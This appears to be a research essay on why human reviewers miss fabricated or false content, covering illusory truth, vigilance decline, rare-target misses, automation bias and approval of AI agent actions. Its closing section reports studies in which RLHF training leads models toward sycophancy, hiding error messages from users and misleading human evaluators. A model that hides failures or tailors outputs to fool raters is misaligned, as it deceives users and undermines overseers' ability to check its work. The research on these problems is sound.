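A small spot check can measure common errors. If 10% of items are false, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one false item, and a sample of 100 will usually estimate the error rate to within about six percentage points. These figures hold whether the collection has ten thousand items or ten million. A reviewer who recognizes only 30% of the false items will see an error rate of about 3%, but can correct for that if someone has measured the recognition rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to people and calculates that 17 tests of staff understanding have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure if a quarter of staff would fail.

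Spot checks can also prevent fabrications that they would seldom catch. Suppose an author gains G from a fabrication and pays a penalty F if a reviewer catches it, which happens with a chance of c. An author who cares only about the average outcome will not fabricate if:

c × F > G

If being caught also takes away the gain, a slightly smaller penalty is enough. For someone who plants one fabrication among the 10,000 items, a sample of 100 gives a c of 1%, so the penalty must be more than 100 times the gain, or more than 333 times with an r of 30%. For someone responsible for all ten fabrications, who faces the same penalty whether caught once or several times, the figures are about 10 and 34 times the total gain. A fine of $3,000, the median for American lawyers in Charlotin's database, may not be enough at such odds, but losing a licence to practise might be.

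To be deterred, the party under review must know, or at least suspect, that an item is false (the lawyers who trusted ChatGPT did not), and be able to leave it out. It must expect checks and be unable to tell which items the reviewer will choose. It must also care about the penalty and weigh it before acting. Deterrence depends on how likely the party thinks it is to be caught, so a secret check deters nobody, and a widely publicised one can deter people more than its true detection rate warrants.

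It is unclear whether an AI system meets these conditions. If nothing inside a model marks a reference as false, the model has no choice to weigh when it produces that reference. Developers can train a model on the errors that reviewers catch, but this corrects its behaviour afterwards and does not require the model to anticipate a penalty. A fine could still deter the company that built or used the system, if the company knows how to reduce the errors.

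## Why does fluent text seem true even to experts?

A reviewer who spot-checks a claim may still accept it because nothing about it seems wrong. That impression comes partly from processing fluency, which is how easily a person reads and understands a text. People tend to take this ease as a sign of truth.

*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people judge a claim by both its content and how easy it felt to process. The ease may have a relevant cause, such as a coherent argument, or an irrelevant one, such as having read the claim before. People are more sensitive to the feeling than to its cause, so they may believe a claim merely because it is familiar. Readers also find information easier to process when it fits what they already believe, according to *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused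 processing are robust*. A plausible fabrication fits its context by definition, so it is also easier to process.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on repetition. Participants read a set of statements, often rating how interesting each one is, and later judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for signs of publication bias. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

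Fluency may not fully explain why repeated statements seem true, because repetition also makes a statement familiar and strengthens the links between its concepts in memory. Experiments that make text easier to read in other ways, such as increasing its visual contrast, have had mixed results.

### Does knowledge protect a reader?

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised participants' truth ratings of false statements even when they knew the right answer. The researchers called this knowledge neglect. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition only affects beliefs about things people don't know. To test this, the study included false statements that contradict common knowledge, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. After rating the statements, participants answered multiple-choice questions that showed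 what each of them knew.

Reading the statements might have changed participants' answers to the later knowledge questions. In 2020, Lisa Fazio therefore measured knowledge before the experiment, and still found that people rated repeated falsehoods as truer than new ones. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (2019), Fazio, Rand and Pennycook found the effect at every level of plausibility.

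To explain these results, the 2015 study compared two models. Let K be the chance that a reader retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that they rely on fluency and answer "true", and G the chance that they guess "true" when they do neither. If readers consult their knowledge first and use fluency only when that fails, the chance that they accept a false statement is:

P(accept) = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

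If fluency comes first, readers consult their knowledge only when they don't rely on fluency:

P(accept) = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

The difference matters most for experts. The table shows both results for illustrative values of F (20%) and G (50%).

| Chance of retrieving the knowledge (K) | False statements accepted, knowledge first | False statements accepted, fluency first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 40% |
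| 90% | 6% | 24% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% |

A perfect expert who relied on knowledge before fluency would accept no falsehoods, but one who relied on fluency first would still accept a fifth of them. The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better.

Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, challenged this conclusion. They argued that a false statement is a poor reminder of the fact it contradicts, so people should recall what they know less often when they read a false statement than when they read a true one. Once they allowed for this, the two models explained seven earlier data sets about equally well. They also doubted that participants in the 2015 study had known that the false statements were false. The study counted a falsehood as known if 60% of an earlier group had answered correctly, and its test of each participant's knowledge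 showed the true and false versions together. Choosing between two versions is easier than noticing that a statement is wrong when it appears alone, as it does for a reviewer.

Shechter and Klauer then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, with 198 people, repetition raised belief by 0.25 standard deviations for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for blatant ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results, unlike the fluency-first model. In the second, 126 students read a hint before each statement. A relevant hint made them much better at telling true from false but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again did better, although its fit was poor this time.

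A month later, *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) reported three experiments that cautiously supported the fluency-first model but could not rule out a revised knowledge-first model. Whether people use fluency or knowledge first is therefore unsettled. Under either model, people accept fewer false statements when they know more, but in Shechter and Klauer's first experiment repetition still had a small effect on blatant falsehoods.

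Schmidt and Heck also told participants roughly what share of the statements were true. In their second experiment, the fluency-first estimate of F was 5% among people told that 30% were true and 22% among those told 70%. Schmidt and Heck see this as a reason to doubt that F measures fluency alone. Even so, repetition had more influence on people who expected most statements to be true, as peer reviewers generally do.

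Judging a statement's accuracy on first reading reduces the effect of repetition on belief. Ye and colleagues found an effect of only 0.10 when participants rated the truth of statements the first time they saw them, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true* (Warren, 2019) describes experiments by Nadia Brashier and colleagues in which this early judgement eliminated the effect for at least two days. But it helped only if participants knew the relevant fact. It did not protect them from the obscure falsehood that Garfield was the twenty-first US president. Reviewers should therefore benefit from judging claims as they read, but mainly on subjects they know well.

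### Errors that experts read past

A reviewer may accept a false claim on first reading, before repetition has made it familiar. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes this Moses illusion as very robust and attributes it to the wrong word being closely related in meaning to the right one. Erickson and Mattson, who first reported the illusion in 1981, found that it disappeared when they replaced Moses with Nixon.

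Plausible fabrications are close to the truth in the same way. Each detail of the invented EFL reference, for example, belonged to the right field, so a reader had little reason to check whether the details belonged together.

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether the illusion disappears in a reader's own field. They asked graduate students in biology and history to answer questions on both subjects and watch for errors. Some questions contained a false assumption, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (they were searching for gold).

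The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later. But they still missed some, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined the errors, so they probably had not just skipped the wrong words. Cantor and Marsh conclude that people often use shortcuts to judge truth instead of recalling what they know, and that even experts sometimes do this with facts they have seen many times.

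An expert's memory therefore helps only if the expert consults it. In terms of the four steps to a catch, these students had selected the item but sometimes failed to check it against what they knew. The check would have taken almost no effort, and the researchers had told them to look for errors. Peer reviewers usually get less explicit instructions and read a much longer text. But the students also had to answer the questions, which may have distracted them, and they had less experience than many professional reviewers.

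Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that participants overlooked many errors in questions even though they later showed that they knew the facts. They also found that missing these errors harmed participants' later memory.

### Length, references and equations

Readers also judge text by features that have little to do with ease of reading. In *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), 200 people with postgraduate degrees rated the quality of two published research abstracts, one about food sharing and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random, that presented an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense in either abstract, but adding it raised the average rating by 4.7 points out of 100.

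| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The equation did not impress people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Eriksson suggests this is because they could evaluate it themselves, though the experiment didn't test that. But the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson also cites a 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. Expertise may therefore protect people best when the misleading feature comes from their own field. An expert in food sharing might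 know the subject well and still rate the abstract more highly because of the equation.

Participants rated quality, not truth, and earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work. The equation was also hard to understand, so fluency can't explain why it helped. It may have worked as a sign of rigour.

Oliveira and colleagues think dense text and many references can create an illusion of validity in AI answers. When they asked four chatbots about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but the longest answer was not correspondingly better. In another test, Gemini described a summit on AI and democracy that never took place. It cited credible sources on topics such a summit might have covered, but none mentioned the event. The researchers also found that evaluators confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency.

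This is weak evidence that length and references mislead people. Only three evaluators and two analysts, all members of the research team, judged the answers, and nobody varied the length or the number of references while keeping the content the same. Eriksson's experiment isolated the feature it tested, so it gives better evidence of cause and effect.

### When fluency is a good guide

Nobody has time to check every claim, so readers need a shortcut. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, point out that fluency and truth are often correlated in the real world, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. But Ye and colleagues cite research in which the illusory truth effect reversed after participants learned to associate fluency with falsehood.

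The shortcut is especially reasonable for professional writing by people. Someone who writes clearly about a technical subject, uses its terms correctly and cites the expected sources has usually studied it. An outsider could fake this only with considerable effort.

Suppose 80% of the documents a reviewer receives are reliable, and 90% of the reliable documents are fluent but only 30% of the unreliable ones are. Of every 100 documents, 72 are reliable and fluent, and 6 are unreliable and fluent. A fluent document therefore has a 92% chance of being reliable (72 out of 78), so fluency is useful evidence.

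Now suppose that every author uses a language model to write, and that 95% of reliable and unreliable documents alike are fluent. A fluent document then has only an 80% chance of being reliable, the same as any other document. A reviewer who still trusts fluent text as much as before will expect about 8% of it to be unreliable, but 20% will be. The numbers are illustrative, but readers can make more mistakes in this way even if authors are as reliable as before and readers are as careful.

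Language models weaken the link between fluency and accuracy because they learn the form of professional writing from many examples and can apply it as easily to false claims as to true ones. Training that rewards persuasive answers may weaken the link further. Some connection probably remains, since better models tend to be both more fluent and more accurate. Language models also help experts who write poorly or in a second language produce fluent text, which makes readers less likely to underrate their work.

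### Do a model's wrong answers look different?

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026), Pandey, Pandey and Raghu tested whether features that users can see distinguish a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. They audited the model that Apple lets developers use in apps on its devices, collecting 3,019 short answers in which it expressed high confidence, 858 right and 2,161 wrong. For each answer, they measured 15 visible features, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence.

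They then trained software to predict from these features which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the software ranked the right one higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For three other small models, the figure ranged from 54% to 64%. The first model's stated confidence was little help because it averaged about 99 out of 100 on factual questions.

This is close to the case where a reader can learn nothing from fluency, but it applies only to small models and short answers. Apple's model has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) and is much less capable than the leading models. A short answer also has little room for features that might reveal whether it is correct. On maths problems that the model worked through at length, response length alone gave a figure of 68%. The software assessed only the surface of each answer, whereas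 a human expert could also recognise a false claim from memory.

Pandey and colleagues got better results by asking the model the same question several times and comparing its answers, which raised the figure to 75% on trivia and 79% on maths. A reader who sees only one answer can't make that comparison, however carefully they read.

### From trivia to professional documents

Few of these experiments resemble expert review. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, 309 of the 366 effects came from trivia and other standard statements. Another 43 came from news headlines, where the effect was less than half as large (0.17 against 0.41). Ye and colleagues suggest that the format of social media news may make readers more cautious, and that researchers often chose headlines that were less ambiguous than the usual trivia.

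The effect could be weaker or stronger for a scientific paper or legal brief. Readers have been asked to judge the document, which should make them less susceptible, and they often have more time and a reputation to protect. But these documents also contain many claims outside any one reader's specialism, where judging accuracy without looking anything up helps little. They restate their main claims too, often in an abstract, the main text and a conclusion. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between repeating a statement word for word and rephrasing it, so restating claims could make them seem truer.

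Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment, using actual reviewers and a complete manuscript. Reviewers rated the methods section higher when the manuscript reported a positive result, even though the methods were identical. But they varied the result, not the fluency of the writing. To measure the effect of fluency, researchers would have to plant the same false claims in well-written and clumsy versions of a manuscript, then compare how often reviewers check and report them.

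## What do limited attention and rare errors do to a careful reviewer?

A reviewer who doesn't trust fluent writing can still miss false items, because attention fades and because people who rarely find errors stop expecting them. Psychologists have mostly measured these effects with radar screens, medical images and cockpit instruments, so some results apply to documents better than others.

### Attention over a long watch

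During the Second World War, British airmen who searched for submarines by radar missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were thoroughly trained and had an obvious reason to try hard. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published laboratory experiments on the problem. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and reported when it skipped a step, which happened only 12 times in 20 minutes. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

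A half-hour break restored performance completely. Feedback did too in some experiments, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Observers might report fewer signals because they become worse at telling signals from other events (a loss of sensitivity), or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter threshold). Klein and Feltmate find good support for the stricter threshold, but researchers still disagree about whether sensitivity also falls. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in most of them. Critics replied that observers in these tasks already make almost no false alarms. A stricter threshold then lowers detections but can't lower false alarms much further, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Some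 recent analyses suggest instead that people stop paying attention for short periods.

A document reviewer has one advantage over a radar operator, because the text stays on the page. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time if the signal remains visible. Long hours alone may therefore matter less for a reviewer than Mackworth's results suggest, if the reviewer keeps looking.

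### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, the share missed rose from 7% to 30% when the base rate of targets fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the base rate of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They also wrongly flagged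 fewer healthy cases in the clinic (20% versus 27%), though that difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists had the skill to see most of the cancers they missed in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of those 15 cancers, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The two settings differed in other ways too, but Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

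Rarity doesn't always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Some misses in these experiments may also be motor errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who repeatedly answer "no" can start answering out of habit before they finish looking.

How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. In a mobile phone game about airport security, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who regularly finds misspelt names and wrong dates in reference lists may therefore still miss an invented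 reference.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it in seven ways, including making people respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. A simpler method worked in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*. Participants always picked the object that looked most like a target, instead of deciding whether one was present, and missed far fewer rare targets. A reviewer could similarly pick the reference in a list that looks most likely to be invented and look it up.

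### How a good reviewer can miss most errors

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's skill from their willingness to flag something. Suppose each item gives the reviewer an impression of how false it seems, which we can express as a number. For sound items, these numbers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For false items the spread is the same, but the mean is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). A higher d′ means that the reviewer is better at telling false items from sound ones. The reviewer flags every item whose number exceeds a threshold t, so:

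Detection rate = Φ(d′ − t)

False alarm rate = Φ(−t)

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If d′ is 2, a neutral threshold lies halfway between the two means, at 1. The reviewer then catches 84% of false items and wrongly flags 16% of sound ones.

The best threshold depends on the base rate p and on k, the cost of a false acceptance divided by the cost of a false alarm:

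t = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d′

If half the items are false and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the neutral threshold is best. If only 2% are false, (1 − p)/p is 49 and the best threshold rises to 2.95. With the same skill, the reviewer now catches only 17% of false items.

This strict threshold reduces the total number of mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 items are false, a reviewer using the neutral threshold misses about 3 of them and raises about 155 false alarms, for a total of roughly 159 mistakes. At the strict threshold, the reviewer misses about 17 and raises about 2 false alarms, for a total of roughly 18 (both totals were calculated before rounding). A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore use a threshold that lets most of the false items through.

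That is a poor aim if a false acceptance does much more harm than a false alarm. The table shows how the best threshold changes as false acceptances become more harmful.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | False items caught | False alarms per 1,000 items | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2 | 69% |
| 10 | 58% | 36 | 25% |
| 49 | 84% | 155 | 10% |
| 100 | 91% | 255 | 7% |

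A miss has to be 49 times as bad as a false alarm to bring the threshold back to neutral, and nine out of ten flags are then wrong. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the reviewer does after a flag. If the reviewer complains to the author about every flag, 155 false complaints would soon ruin the reviewer's reputation. If the reviewer only spends a minute looking up each flagged reference, they would do about 172 searches at the neutral threshold and find 17 of the 20 fabrications in under three hours. Looking up all 1,000 references would take almost 17 hours.

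This only works if false items look at least somewhat suspicious. In Pandey and colleagues' tests of a small language model, ranking answers by their visible features put a right answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.18. A reader who relied on those features would have to flag 79% of the right answers to catch 84% of the wrong ones. Changing the threshold can't make up for such weak evidence, so the reviewer needs better evidence, which a source check usually provides. With a d′ of 4, a reviewer who considers misses and false alarms equally bad catches 85% of false items at a 2% base rate and raises only one or two false alarms per 1,000 items.

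Radiologists flagged a fifth of the healthy test cases even in the clinic, so they don't treat the two mistakes as equally serious. Under the formulas, the error rates that Evans and colleagues reported give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, which suggests that the radiologists' threshold wasn't the only thing that changed. This estimate is rough, because it combines several readers and rests on only 50 cancers. An earlier laboratory study found that prevalence did not affect radiologists' ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. Still, people who expect to find nothing may also search less thoroughly.

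### Missing what you are not looking for

A reviewer searching for one thing may look straight at another problem and fail to notice it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to find small growths called nodules in CT scans of the lungs. They added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

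The gorilla had no medical meaning, so overlooking it would not have harmed a patient. It was also dark, while nodules are bright, and the radiologists had good reason to ignore dark shapes. But peer reviewers direct their attention in a similar way when they judge a paper's methods and novelty. NeurIPS reviewers missed even the references whose first author was "Firstname Lastname", which were about as conspicuous as a fabrication can be.

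Finding one problem can also make people less likely to find the next. Radiologists have studied this effect, called satisfaction of search, for more than 50 years (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*). Experiments have given mixed results on whether it happens because people stop looking once they have found something. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026, *Satisfaction of search*) placed faint and conspicuous faces in photographs of natural scenes and found evidence that people did stop early.

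The effect may be smaller than many studies suggest. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the usual way of calculating it is biased and can produce an effect where none exists. When they corrected two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Greenhalgh's early stopping at the BMJ is a different case, because a journal can ask reviewers for flaws they noticed but didn't list, but not for flaws they missed because they stopped searching.

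### Wrong advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied it in flight simulators in the 1990s. They distinguished missing a problem because the automation gave no warning from following a wrong instruction despite better evidence against it. In their 1998 experiment, professional pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance did not help. But in a later experiment with students, holding them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did reduce errors.

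Experience only partly protects reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists score 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw scores they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten scores were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when it was wrong |
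|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but their accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points. The researchers invented the advice and made it wrong far more often than a useful product's would be, so these figures don't show how often AI misleads radiologists in practice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a similar result for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

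Training in the use of AI did not prevent the problem either. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. One group received correct recommendations, while the other received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group given correct recommendations and 73.3% in the group given errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

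The loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. But the comparison group had correct AI advice, so some of the difference may be the benefit of good advice. The trial did not measure how the physicians would have done alone. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a comparable gap. Clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not vary with whether the tool was right.

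People may also recognise an error and follow the AI's advice anyway. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists scored breast images and then recommended what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases where they gave the correct score despite wrong AI advice, they still chose the treatment plan that matched the advice. They failed at the last of the four steps to catching an error, as did the California judge who copied a citation that a lawyer had already exposed.

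Physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. A reviewer can avoid this by writing down a judgement first, but some tasks don't allow it. Someone checking an AI-written report, for example, has to start from what the AI wrote.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents take actions, such as running commands or sending email, and many ask their users to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of requests were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

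To find out what users miss, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests, even though each request stays on the screen until the user answers. This is contrary to Broadbent's conclusion about visible signals. Part of the decline may reflect differences between people, since those who click fastest may also reach the most requests.

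Anthropic had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also knew they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Users can be more critical in other settings, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work.

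People did much better in an experiment with more frequent problems. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. This is consistent with the rare-target effect, but the plain-language descriptions of each action and the short sessions may also have helped. Some of the approvals were also hardly mistakes. Thirty of 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and without that action the approval rate falls to 32%.

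Another group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up. They felt about as much in control as the other participants, so a supervisor's sense of control is a poor indicator of how much they catch.

Many users avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. However, users who approve actions automatically may still supervise their agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt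 their agents more often.

### When does a second reader help?

If two readers each catch 30% of false items and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Three readers catch 66%. Adding readers will also produce more false alarms.

A second reader is most useful when the first has missed something through a momentary lapse. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which 22 people searched the same images twice. When all the targets were easy to see, they erred both times on 4.8% of the images, about what random lapses would produce. When one target was faint, they erred both times on 17.8%. A plausible fabrication resembles the faint target, because it looks normal to every reader. A second reader who also judges by appearance will tend to miss the same items, but one who knows a different field or checks sources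 may not.

Readers can also rely on each other, as the lawyer who signed the brief in *Mata* relied on a colleague. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, pairs who searched together for rare targets did no better than people searching alone.

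Two readers don't have to rely on each other much to cancel the benefit of having a second one. If each would catch 30% of errors alone, but reliance lowers each reader's rate below about 16%, the pair catches fewer errors than one reader working alone, because 1 − 0.84² is just under 30%. An organisation that adds a reviewer may therefore lower its detection rate while its procedures look stricter.

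Reviewers who work separately and record their findings before comparing them have less chance to rely on each other. For source checks, dividing the work can be better still. If two reviewers each have time to look up half of a paper's references, they will cover all of them by splitting the list, but only 75% on average if each picks half at random.

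## Does training on human approval make an AI's errors harder to catch?

Journal reviewers and auditors influence which errors get through, but the people who rate a language model's outputs during training also influence which errors the model makes next. RLHF penalises only the errors that raters notice, so it shifts the remaining errors towards the kind they miss. This can happen without anyone, including the model, intending to deceive.

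### How selection changes the errors

Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes 100 errors in a batch of work. Raters catch 80% of the 50 that are easy to notice and 20% of the 50 that are hard. Each round of training removes the errors that raters caught and leaves the rest. The first round removes 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones, so the next batch contains 10 easy errors and 40 hard ones.

| Round | Errors | Caught | Missed | Detection rate |
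|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 16 | 34 | 32% |
| 3 | 34 | 8 | 26 | 24% |

Caught errors fall by 84%, but missed errors fall by only 48%, so a developer who counts only caught errors will overestimate the model's improvement. Correcting for the detection rate doesn't help if that rate is out of date. Dividing the 8 catches in the third round by the original rate of 50% gives an estimate of 16 errors, when there are 34.

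Training still helps in this example, because fewer errors get past the raters each round. But if the model also produces 50% more work each round, the number of errors raters miss rises from 50 to 51, then to about 59.

The example also assumes that a correct output replaces every caught error. If the task is beyond the model, the replacement may be another error. If a hard error replaces every caught one, the total number of errors stays at 100, and raters miss 50, then 74, then 79.

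Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out a general condition for when training makes an unwanted trait more common. They were mainly interested in sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the condition applies to any trait. They assume that training raises the reward while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point, as RLHF usually does. For a trait that an output either has or lacks, their result amounts to:

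new odds of the trait = old odds × m₁ / m₀

Here r is an output's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward outputs. The average of e^(βr) is m₁ for the original model's outputs that have the trait and m₀ for those that lack it. If m₁ is larger than m₀, training makes the trait more common.

Suppose that 60% of a model's outputs are correct, 20% contain an obvious error and 20% contain a hidden one. Raters approve of everything except the obvious errors, and training makes approved outputs four times as likely relative to the others. Correct outputs then rise to 71% and obvious errors fall to 6%, but hidden errors rise from 20% to 24%. The model is more accurate overall but makes more errors that its raters can't see. Stronger training can't push hidden errors above 25% in this example, because raters approve of them no more than they approve of correct outputs. If raters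 prefer the false answer, as they may when it matches their views, hidden errors can exceed 25%.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing. A developer could use the same approach for other traits, but only if somebody can measure them, and errors that raters miss are hard to measure.

Raters may also miss errors because they see only part of the work. In the simplest example in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an AI assistant tries to install some software and fails. It can leave the error message visible or send it somewhere the user won't look. A user who takes the absence of an error message as good news will prefer the output with the message hidden, so training favours hiding it.

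Lang and colleagues define overestimation as how far a rater's estimate of the work's value exceeds its true value. They prove that if training on such ratings leads to anything worse than the best possible behaviour, the system increases this overestimation, gives up some real value to make a good impression, or both. The proof applies to a simplified model of raters. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system behaved, including how often it hid failures, and reasoned perfectly from that.

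### The first direct test

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested with human participants whether training on human approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The models were Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters.

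For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two reward models, one on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers simulated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

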